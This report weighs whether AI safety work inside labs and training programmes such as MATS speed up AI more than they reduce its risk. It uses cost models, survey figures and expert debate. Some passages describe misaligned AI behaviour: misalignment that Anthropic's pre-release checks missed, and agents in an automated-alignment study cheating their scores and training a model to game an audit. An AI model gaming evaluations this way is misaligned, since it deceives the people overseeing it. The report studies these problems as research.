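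Anthropic's security incidents are a recent test of the argument about reassurance. Anthropic later found that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. Anyone who trusted those checks thought the models were safer than they were, as Remmelt would predict. But Anthropic's staff investigated the failure, published the result and added new tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside its permitted targets. A company with no safety team might have learned less from the same incidents and told the public less about them.

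When Irving left industry for the British government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work in labs improves safety but also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the arguments that the safety benefit outweighs the speedup were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". So he accepted the critics' main factual claim but rejected their conclusion for at least some of the work.

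### Ngo's thesis and an answer from Anthropic

Ngo argues more broadly that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He attributes this to a chain of justifications. Some researchers worked directly on the hard parts of alignment, others worked on RLHF to prepare for that, and Amodei scaled up language models partly to help the RLHF researchers. By this reasoning, building the most powerful language model in the world counted as helping alignment.

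Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), is one of his examples. The company's researchers built an assistant so that they could train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The overlap also appears in how Anthropic divided its research in 2023 into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and alignment science. The second category covers training methods such as RLHF, which Anthropic said are often economically valuable. It argued that RLHF was still real safety research, because later safety methods depended on it and because profitable alignment work encourages companies to do more.

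Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, which he says would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. He is confident, however, that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. Another commenter objected that the researchers he criticises had expected some speed-up and thought the benefits would outweigh it, so he can't show that they failed without weighing the speed-up against the benefits. Ngo answered that his main evidence was the quality of their reasoning, which he thinks they bent to suit what they already wanted to do. If he is right, donors should put little trust in insiders' estimates of their own effect, but they still wouldn't know what the true effect was.

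Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote in a long reply that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change his own work if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had described the harm carefully while assuming that the benefit was close to zero.

Marks listed ways in which current AI is better than it could have been. Models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor. They are also useful for some tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another model behaved. He thinks earlier safety work probably contributed to all of this. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck.

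They also disagreed about whether solving today's problems early is useful. One commenter argued that companies will fix obvious faults anyway, because they drive customers away. Safety researchers who help fix them sooner, the commenter said, bring the next generation of models closer and leave others less time to work on less obvious problems. Someone replied that early work could still matter if a fault is obvious enough for a company to fix but not alarming enough to make the world stop and wait. Marks added that very intelligent models are valuable even when they're poorly aligned, so leaving the faults alone might not slow companies down much.

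Marks concedes that someone trying to improve the world is very unlikely to do it best by speeding up their favourite AI company. He would rather see them at an independent group such as Redwood Research or on a company's safety team. He considers the hope of gaining political influence inside a company a weak reason to do capabilities work. He sees no shortage of such influence at Anthropic, because many of its capabilities staff already care about safety and its leaders respond to good arguments. One way he judges whether his research is helpful is to ask if he would want every AI developer to have it. He admits that he now publishes less, partly because some of his team's work also makes models more valuable and he would have to fight colleagues to release it.

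### Using AI to do alignment research

Marks expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of the research, which it has already begun to do. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

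Safety researchers hope to use the same ability to speed up alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models that help build their successors could help alignment research just as much. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and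 the agents shared their findings before trying again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five tests. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing only the easiest version of a fault.

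The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The difference in price is more striking, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150.

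The study also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss large drops. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, and the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

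In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was training the model to do well on the same kind of automated audit that produced this score. Anthropic's real pre-release checks had missed serious misalignment in other models, so a good audit result is limited evidence of safety.

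The agents read research, propose a training method, test it and try again. Someone could use much the same system to build more capable models by replacing the deception tests with coding tests, and Anthropic has released the system for anyone to use. Ngo thinks an earlier attempt to automate alignment research could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily.

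In the earlier model, if AI tools double the speed of both capabilities and safety research, dangerous AI arrives in four years instead of eight, and the 1,000 safety researchers still do the equivalent of 8,000 researcher-years of work. If the tools triple the speed of capabilities research but only double the speed of safety research, the total falls to about 5,300 researcher-years.

However, companies will automate capabilities research anyway because it is profitable. If they triple its speed and safety researchers refuse to use the same tools, the safety field does only about 2,700 researcher-years of work. Automating alignment would double that. The gain would be canceled only if automating alignment sped up capabilities research by another factor of two, which seems unlikely because companies already have a strong incentive to do that work themselves. The argument for automating alignment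 is therefore strong if what matters is the total amount of safety work.

It is much weaker if alignment depends on a long chain of theoretical steps. The agents succeeded on problems where they could use a program to check within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. Nobody has such a test for a new theory of how minds pursue goals. If capabilities research triples in speed and the theorists' work does not, the theorists have less than three years to do work that takes almost eight, and any further speed-up in capabilities from automated alignment research leaves them even less time.

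### How difficulty changes the value of inside work

If alignment is easy, the main danger is again that a company will skip a safeguard that would have worked, so the February change to Anthropic's policy is most worrying in this case. A few employees who insist on the safeguard could then do more good than a large research team.

The argument for safety jobs in AI companies is strongest at the middle level, where researchers need to test many methods on the newest models and quickly apply what they learn. Automated researchers would also help, but if they speed up safety and capabilities work equally, the total stays at 8,000 researcher-years, short of the 8,500 required. To close that gap, safety work would have to speed up at least 6% more than capabilities work. Founding Anthropic was a good decision at this level if its safety research and its influence on rivals outweighed the time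 lost to a faster race.

At the hard level, the theorists in the model had 18 days to spare, and one more leading company could easily have eliminated that margin. Ngo doesn't object to some researchers working on easy versions of the problem, which he thinks Leike is doing, unless the side effects make the hard versions harder to solve. Faster commercial progress is one such side effect. If Anthropic paused for a few weeks while its competitors kept going, the theorists would not regain the lost time, so the pace of the whole industry matters far more here than one company's restraint.

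If nobody can solve alignment in time, safety researchers inside AI companies can help most by proving it. They have the strongest models and could show that the available methods fail on them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this if it found itself in this situation. Its employees and investors would lose a great deal of money if governments then stopped AI development. That would make the evidence unusually persuasive if Anthropic published it, but it would also give the company unusually strong reasons to doubt the evidence first.

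## MATS and the cost of training researchers

Many safety researchers, including some at Anthropic and its competitors, began in a fellowship called MATS. It pairs newcomers with mentors from AI companies, the UK AISI and independent groups such as Redwood Research. MATS says it has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Critics of field-building worry about the other alumni, and about whether the 80% are doing research that will matter.

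About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. According to MATS, a language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, software scored most of the others, and about 120 people received offers. That is an acceptance rate of about 5%, down from the 15% that MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, once gave. Most fellows already have technical training. In 2023 the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and a tenth were undergraduates.

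Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley, in London or remotely. They write a research plan, and at the end they present a poster at a symposium. MATS gives each fellow a research manager, who checks on progress and helps with stalled projects. Some fellows stay on for a longer extension.

Each fellow in the summer 2026 cohort received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. For 120 fellows, that comes to about $3.2 million, before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 and now runs three fellowships a year. The mentors' time may matter more than the money. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors told MATS that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects.

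### The defence from 2023

In May 2023 MATS replied to people who thought programmes like it were growing the field too fast. It answered the charge that it fed capabilities research by arguing that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway, that it selected people who wanted to reduce the risk, and that one more safety researcher did more good than several capabilities researchers did harm.

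The claim that fellows would have gone into AI anyway is plausible for doctoral students in machine learning. If such a student would have joined a capabilities team without MATS, MATS did not cause the harm. But the same reasoning reduces the benefit, because some fellows would have done safety research anyway. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they would have done that season without the program. About 37% said they would have done alignment research on their own or with another mentor, while 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. MATS may have made the 37% better researchers, but it did not draw them away from capabilities work.

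But one former fellow told MATS that they would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups and on specialist job boards and forums. It expected applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk and paid much less than industry internships. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd defends low pay as a way to select for people who care about the work, because accepting less money is a costly signal of motivation.

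The signal is not very costly, though. A fellow gives up a few months of industry pay and may get a reference from a well-known researcher in return. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, they listed a stronger résumé almost as often as better skills. Both would help someone get a highly paid capabilities job.

Mentors' judgements are more reassuring. In the winter of 2023–24, they rated 85% of fellows at six or more out of ten for motivation, where five described someone who might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. A critic pointed out that many of these mentors worked at or closely with leading AI companies, so they might not notice if a fellow mainly wanted a prestigious job there. Mentors at those companies gave lower ratings than the others did, and Kidd thought this was probably both because they were stricter and because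 their fellows were less committed.

Selection has changed since then. For summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants in experimental research using a formula that gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Applicants described their motivation on the first form, but it was not a separate part of the formula. MATS also advertised that cohort by sponsoring a podcast that reaches many people outside the AI safety community. Mentors still make the final choice and can turn down someone who seems uninterested in the risks of AI.

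### One safety researcher for ten others, or for a hundred

MATS also estimated in 2023 that it would take the harm from 5 to 10 added capabilities researchers to cancel the good from one added safety researcher. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things with no bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy discoveries left. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and expected the other fellows to outweigh them easily if it did.

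In March 2026 someone from MATS, apparently Kidd, revised this estimate in a comment on the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's essay. The commenter put the exchange rate closer to 100 but gave no calculation for it, and said 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter also reported that MATS alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

If the rate is 10, eight safety researchers do 80 times as much good as one capabilities researcher does harm. The harm from MATS would then equal the good only if 10 out of every 11 graduates went into capabilities. If the rate is 100, it would take 100 out of every 101. At rates this high, whether MATS does more good than harm depends far more on whether the rate is right than on where its graduates go.

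There is good reason to doubt the 2023 estimate, because it compared a median fellow with a median capabilities researcher, and people who get through such a competitive selection are unlikely to become median capabilities researchers. MATS listed three early alumni who said they worked on capabilities, and two of them were doing pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is central to making models more capable. If one person on such a team speeds up dangerous AI as much as 20 median capabilities researchers do, an exchange rate of 10 falls to one half for that person.

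The safety researchers may also be well above the median, which would raise the rate again. But MATS justified a high rate by arguing that most capabilities research is irrelevant to dangerous AI. Much safety research could also turn out to be irrelevant to preventing a catastrophe, and it should then be discounted in the same way.

### Where the alumni went

The 8 to 1 ratio is much worse than an earlier survey suggested. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, the ratio was 35 to 1.

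Part of the gap comes from late replies. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities answered after MATS had prepared its statistics. Including them would raise the share to three of 74, or 4.1%, and lower the ratio to about 12 to 1. MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also replied late.

People could also choose more than one category, and some members of company safety teams chose both alignment and capabilities. One of the three alumni described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Another was working with startups meant to make AI safer, which many people would not count as capabilities research. A ratio of alignment to capabilities jobs depends heavily on how someone classifies such cases.

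Alumni who left the field may also have been less likely to answer. About 85 people from those programmes did not reply in time. If they were doing safety research at the same rate as those who replied, about 14 of them, or one in six, would have to be working on capabilities to bring the overall ratio of safety to capabilities researchers to 8 to 1. That is far more than the one in 72 among those who replied, but it is believable for people who had lost interest in AI safety.

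Finally, the newer figure comes from following careers over time. The 2024 survey covered people who had finished by summer 2023, and some have probably changed jobs since. Later cohorts also graduated when AI companies were hiring much more. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, usually from public information, so the newer count probably includes many people who never filled in a survey. For these reasons, 8 to 1 is the better figure, although MATS did not explain in the comment how it classified the jobs.

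It also fits MATS's claim that about 80% of alumni work in safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% of alumni work in capabilities and the remaining 10% do something else. Of 446 alumni, that would be about 357 in safety or security and 45 in capabilities.

The 2025 survey doesn't help much. It had 123 self-selected respondents, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. For one group of 18 alumni, MATS's analysis puts 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. Some may have counted their employer as both, but these figures still can't separate safety work from capabilities work.

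### A better ratio and faster AI

Another participant in the March 2026 discussion argued that field-building would be worthwhile even if half of the trainees went into capabilities work. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains 1,000 more people. If 500 go into capabilities and 500 into safety, there will be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, and the ratio will improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

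The arithmetic is right, but a better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is not enough. In this example the ratio improves if more than one in eleven trainees goes into safety, so a programme could improve it while sending 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety. The goal is to finish more safety work before dangerous AI arrives, and the extra capabilities researchers make it arrive sooner.

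To work out how much closer, we need to estimate how much a given number of people speeds up progress. A forum comment written soon after ChatGPT appeared, apparently by Paul Christiano, does this roughly. He guessed that 10% more people in capabilities research would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power. He also guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%.

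In the commenter's example, 500 people enlarge the capabilities field by 5%, which would make progress about 1.5% faster. If dangerous AI were eight years away, as in the earlier model, it would arrive about 43 days sooner. The safety field would still do about 11,800 researcher-years of work instead of 8,000, which is a very good trade if total work is what matters. But the theorists in the model had only 18 days to spare, so they would run out of time even though the ratio had improved.

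MATS's real effect is probably much smaller. If 45 alumni join a capabilities field of 10,000, progress speeds up by about 0.14%, which brings dangerous AI about four days closer. By Christiano's other guess, the side effects of 357 safety researchers would bring it at most another nine or ten days closer. Together, these would use up most, but not all, of the theorists' 18 days. These estimates also assume that none of these people would have done the same work without MATS, so they overstate the loss.

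However, the field size of 10,000 is invented. If only 2,000 people do the research that advances the leading models, and all 45 alumni joined them, we would lose about 20 days from those alumni alone.

Someone who replied to Christiano raised a different problem, that averages can miss the few people who matter most. They argued that safety researchers had come up with some of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano answered that companies gain more from spending money on larger models than from clever ideas, and that safety-minded people had sped up AI mostly by helping to build such models.

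That is a good defence of ordinary safety research, but it also means that a few people in the right jobs can have a disproportionately large effect. MATS expects most of its benefit to come from its most promising fellows, and its harm could be just as concentrated. About 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. If one of these startups grew into a leading AI company, as Anthropic did, it could speed up AI development more than all the other alumni combined.

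### A worked example

This example is original to this report, and its numbers are assumptions chosen for clarity. Of 90 alumni, 80 do safety research and 10 do capabilities research, which matches the ratio MATS reports. Each capabilities researcher does 1 unit of harm. Each safety researcher also does 0.1 units, through side effects such as making AI products more useful.

Only some safety research will turn out to be relevant to preventing a catastrophe, and q is the share that does. A safety researcher whose work is entirely relevant does 10 units of good, so the average safety researcher does 10q. The programme's net effect is then:

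80 × (10q − 0.1) − 10

The net benefit is zero when q, the share of the research that is relevant, is 2.25%. Above that share, the programme does more good than harm.

That test seems easy to pass, but it gets harder if relevant research does less good or if the people who leave for capabilities work are unusually effective. The last column of the table assumes that each of the 10 does as much harm as ten ordinary capabilities researchers.

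| Good done by a safety researcher whose work is entirely relevant | Break-even q, ordinary capabilities alumni | Break-even q, capabilities alumni who do ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.225% | 1.35% |
| 10 units | 2.25% | 13.5% |
| 1 unit | 22.5% | Cannot break even |

The side effects of safety research matter less. By Christiano's two guesses, a safety researcher could speed up AI at most a third as much as a capabilities researcher. Using a third instead of a tenth raises the break-even share from 2.25% to about 4.6%.

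On these assumptions, MATS could do harm if most of its research is irrelevant, or if even relevant research does little good. Whether either is true depends on how difficult alignment is.

### Which research would count

At the middle level of difficulty, where practical experiments on current models are enough, much of what fellows do could be relevant, because most of MATS's research is of this kind. In the winter of 2023–24, 44% of it was on interpretability, 18% on testing models or demonstrating dangers, and 17% on overseeing or controlling models. At this level, a value of q well above 22.5% would be reasonable, and the programme would pass every test in the table except one, which is impossible to pass.

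If alignment depends on new theory instead, q could be very low. Theory was only one of five tracks open to applicants in summer 2026, alongside experimental research, policy and strategy, technical governance and compute infrastructure. Kidd accepts that the most useful kind of research depends on how hard the problem is. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, another research fellowship, partly because its more speculative work might be critical in the worst cases. He also describes about half of MATS's technical research as basic, but he includes interpretability, which theorists may not consider basic enough.

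John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that so many people work on oversight, control and testing because these subjects are easier, and that the stronger researchers he meets tend to work on the foundations. His evidence, how clever people seemed to him in conversation and presentations, is weak. Kidd disagrees that the popular subjects are easier. He thinks they attract more people because researchers have different views of the problem and the work is more clearly defined.

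Still, clearly defined work may give beginners a misleading sense of progress. Another critic, whom Kidd quotes, imagined two beginners. Alice spends a few months on a hard theoretical problem, realises that she has made no headway and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on Irving's debate method and gets some small but tangible results. Bob feels that he is making progress, but Alice may have learned more about what it would take to solve alignment.

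One reader thought Alice could be making a big mistake, because a practical solution may work for the AI systems people actually build even if the worst version of her problem has no solution. Nobody knows yet which of them is right. But a programme that judges its fellows by what they publish will tend to count Bob as the success. MATS reports more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations, but we can learn very little about q from these figures.

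MATS responds to this uncertainty by diversifying. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund and said it supports many different theories of how to make AI safe. This makes it unlikely that all of its research will be irrelevant, but some of it probably will be, however difficult alignment turns out to be. If a programme divides its fellows equally between five approaches and only one matters, q is 20%. That is far above the break-even point if relevant research does 10 units of good, but just below the break-even point if relevant research does 1 unit.

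Kidd also hopes that AI systems will eventually do much of the research that would take people decades, and do it much faster. Basic research could then be useful even if nobody finishes it before AI becomes very capable, because AI systems could build on it. That would raise q for theory, provided people could check the results.

If alignment is easy, q may be high, but companies would have solved most of the problem anyway. Each safety researcher would then do less good, perhaps closer to 1 unit than to 10, so the programme has to pass the stricter test.

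The example is least useful at the hard level, because adding up good and harm only works if one can make up for the other, and it can't if theorists run out of time. MATS recognised a version of this problem in 2023. It was trying to have as many people work in parallel as was prudent, but said that careful sequential work would make more sense if advanced AI was further away. MATS's approach is reasonable unless the theorists could only just finish in time.

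### Crowding and deference

Training can also make the field less effective. In 2023, MATS responded to critics who feared that it would train more researchers than anyone could employ. People who cannot find a safety job are the most likely to accept a capabilities job, so a shortage of safety jobs would waste talent and add to the harm from capabilities work. MATS said that three of its alumni had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that hired others, and that it expected new funders to arrive. New funders did arrive, but one former fellow said in the 2024 survey that they had been applying for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they could make a difference.

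Whether the field is crowded also depends on how much work there is to do. Kidd tried to estimate how many researchers it needs. He assumed that aligning advanced AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme (810,000 person-years, by his estimate), that AI tools would make each researcher 30 times as productive, and that they would have three years to finish. Each researcher would then do the equivalent of 90 person-years of work, so the field would need 9,000 researchers, several times as many as it has. One reader replied that the assumptions did not fit together well enough for the result to be informative. Another pointed out that the calculation leaves out work that has to be done in sequence, so it will always seem to show that the field needs more people.

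Fellows may also defer too much to their mentors, which is a subtler problem. MATS tells them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks without simply adopting the same views. In 2023 it asked each fellow to write a plan explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help. It also mixed fellows from different research groups in housing and discussions, and several fellows changed mentors when their interests changed.

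However, Kidd has described a common kind of fellow as someone who doesn't know what to do, tries something that a decent number of apparent experts consider worthwhile, and learns about the field along the way. He thinks this is good, and for a beginner it probably is. But if the experts are wrong, many people could repeat the same mistake. If all three cohorts in a year were as large as the summer one, MATS would train about 360 people a year for a field that had little more than a thousand people in 2025. Its choice of mentors could therefore shift the direction of the field.

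Some fellows may also learn how to run experiments without properly understanding why advanced AI might be dangerous. This matters most when they choose a job. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, the three most popular organisations were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A fellow who joins one of their safety teams may later get an offer from a capabilities team. If they came mainly for the research and haven't thought hard about the risks, they may see little difference between the two jobs and accept without asking what the work would speed up.

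On the other hand, capabilities researchers who went through MATS know more about safety than their colleagues. They might notice a danger sooner or move back into safety work when the evidence changes. At least one alumnus joined a company's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could.

MATS could reduce the harm by keeping more of its alumni out of capabilities work, but it may do more good by choosing better research. In the worked example, having all 10 capabilities researchers leave AI altogether would have avoided 10 units of harm, while raising the share of relevant research from 5% to 10% would have added 40 units of good.

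## Coefficient Giving's grants for recruitment and training

An 11-person team at Coefficient Giving funds recruitment and training across the field, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS is one of its largest grantees. Other large grantees include BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, Tarbell, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs conferences), and Constellation and LISA (which run shared offices in Berkeley and London). The team also supports many university groups. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI received $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists about $2.3 million for two research fellowships and a conference.

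Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that covers other global dangers besides AI, such as pandemics, and helps to strengthen the effective altruism movement, though the team now works mostly on AI. In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent about as much on finding and training people as on technical safety research, which received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

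Berger writes that the organisation began by funding talent pipelines and small research centres because the field had few people and no clear strategy. In early 2025 his staff still thought a lack of talent, as well as money, was holding back technical research. He also discloses that his wife joined MATS in December as a research manager.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who works on the team, explains the basic argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone who could do useful safety research could nearly double their lifetime impact by spending a little of their time persuading an equally talented friend to do it for life, because they would lose only a small part of their own career and gain almost all of their friend's.

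Bergal acted on this argument. From 2021 she split her time between technical grants and capacity-building, then moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grants have since become more competitive with capacity-building, but she still believes that many of the people Redwood, Apollo or Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining a recruitment organisation. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two.

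The argument holds only if the recruiter's own work is no better than the recruit's and talented people are reasonably easy to persuade. It also assumes that the recruit would not have joined anyway and has enough time to do useful work.

Suppose a recruiter gives up one year of research to recruit someone who then works for 29 years. If the recruit is half as productive as the recruiter, and the recruiter made them only 10 percentage points more likely to join, the expected gain is 29 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.45 years, which is still more than the year the recruiter gave up. But if dangerous AI is eight years away, the recruit has only seven years to work and the gain falls to 0.35 years, so the recruiter would need three such recruits to make up for the lost year. A decent programme can recruit that many, but its multiplier is much smaller than the example of the friend suggests.

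One commenter on Bergal's essay, who expected AI to overtake the best human experts in 2028, guessed that half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. A reply, apparently from Bergal, said that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year. Another commenter thought the objection mattered little because most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand AI and what to do about it, and hardly any comes from research. That view is a good reason to keep recruiting, but not to spend so much of the money on training researchers.

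What the recruit would have done otherwise also matters. Another commenter said they had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI, whatever their skills. Someone replied that two doctors they knew had moved from public health to AI safety and were doing exceptional work. Even if so, the loss of their public-health work, which was also valuable, offsets some of the gain.

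Recruits can also become recruiters. Bergal tells the stories of nine people who entered the field, five of whom now work mainly on grantmaking, training, events or outreach. She chose these people to illustrate her case, so the proportion means little. A chain of recruiters does good only if it eventually brings in people who reduce the danger directly. If the average recruit speeds up AI more than they make it safer, recruits who bring in others increase the harm.

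### What the survey measured

The team's best evidence that people are easy enough to persuade comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023. The second covered 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and people early in their careers. They were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from.

| Influence | Respondents who named it in 2023 |
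|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 2% |

Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This suggests that deliberate recruitment helps bring people into the field.

Bergal acknowledges that the team found some of the survey's respondents through organisations it funds, and that people may have been more likely to mention those organisations because the organisations' funder was asking. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the results. For illustration, if 100 of the respondents had come through grantees and all of them had named one, about 42% of the other 229 would have named one too, which is still high.

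The survey also mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and BlueDot's course were still small. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's course. Both programmes are now among the team's largest grantees, so the survey is better evidence about university groups than about much of what the team funds today.

A person can also credit a programme that did not change where they ended up. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, says that a career grant and a fellowship were very important to him, but that he would probably have entered the field without them, only later. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, seems to have been less certain to enter it. He expected to go into finance before he spoke to 80,000 Hours, and later nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which he runs, would definitely not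 exist without MATS. All three would give the same kind of answer in a survey, even though the programmes affected them to very different degrees.

Most importantly, the survey can't show that the careers did good. Respondents reported what had led them to their jobs, not what those jobs did to the risk from AI. Someone whose safety research mainly helped a company sell a stronger model would raise the score of the university group that recruited them as much as someone who prevented a dangerous release. The survey also left out most people who attended a programme and then lost interest, and it didn't compare the results with the programmes' costs.

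### The price of a research year

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares the costs of four student programmes with their estimated benefits. It presents a model built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that ran one of the programmes. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

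For each participant, the model calculates:

chance and value of a research career × ability × the sum over 60 years of (hours worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The gain is 1.16 research years per student (0.02 × 58) and 11.6 in total, or 58 research years per $1 million.

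The full model also considers differences in ability, subject and career stage. It gives these results:

| Use of money | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
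| Funding a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a very able doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

A student group therefore spends about $7,000 for each research year it gains, while Atlas spends more than $200,000. The student group is almost as cost-effective as paying an excellent scientist directly, which broadly supports the team's enthusiasm for such groups. CAIS ran the summer course itself, so it was at least willing to publish an unflattering estimate of its own work.

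The figures are rough, though, and CAIS describes the assumptions behind them as first-pass guesses. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme, so the modellers tried to err on the side of optimism. A reader who checked the published code could not find the assumption that the directly funded researchers were ten times as able as average.

The model's results depend heavily on some of its guesses. It discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, because an early contributor can shape a small field, so research done eight years from now counts about a sixth as much as research done today. Together with lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI, this discount reduces the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 research years per $1 million to 340. Two plausible views about which research is relevant could give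 results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

The model also leaves out the harm critics worry about. A graduate who does work irrelevant to safety counts as zero, even if that work speeds up AI.

To add harm to the simplest example, suppose that a fifth of the research years go into capabilities, and that a capabilities year does a tenth as much harm as a safety year does good, in line with the exchange rate that MATS proposed in 2023. The total falls from 11.6 to 11.6 × (0.8 − 0.02), or about 9 years, and the programme still looks good. But if the safety research is 1,000 times less relevant and the harm stays the same, the total becomes 11.6 × (0.0008 − 0.02), or about −0.2 years. In the published model, a disagreement about relevance affects only how much good a programme does, but with harm included it can also affect whether the programme does more good than harm.

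### The funder's account of harm

Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do real damage, for example when programmes misrepresent the main ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. These are mostly harms to the field, and her list doesn't explicitly include speeding up AI.

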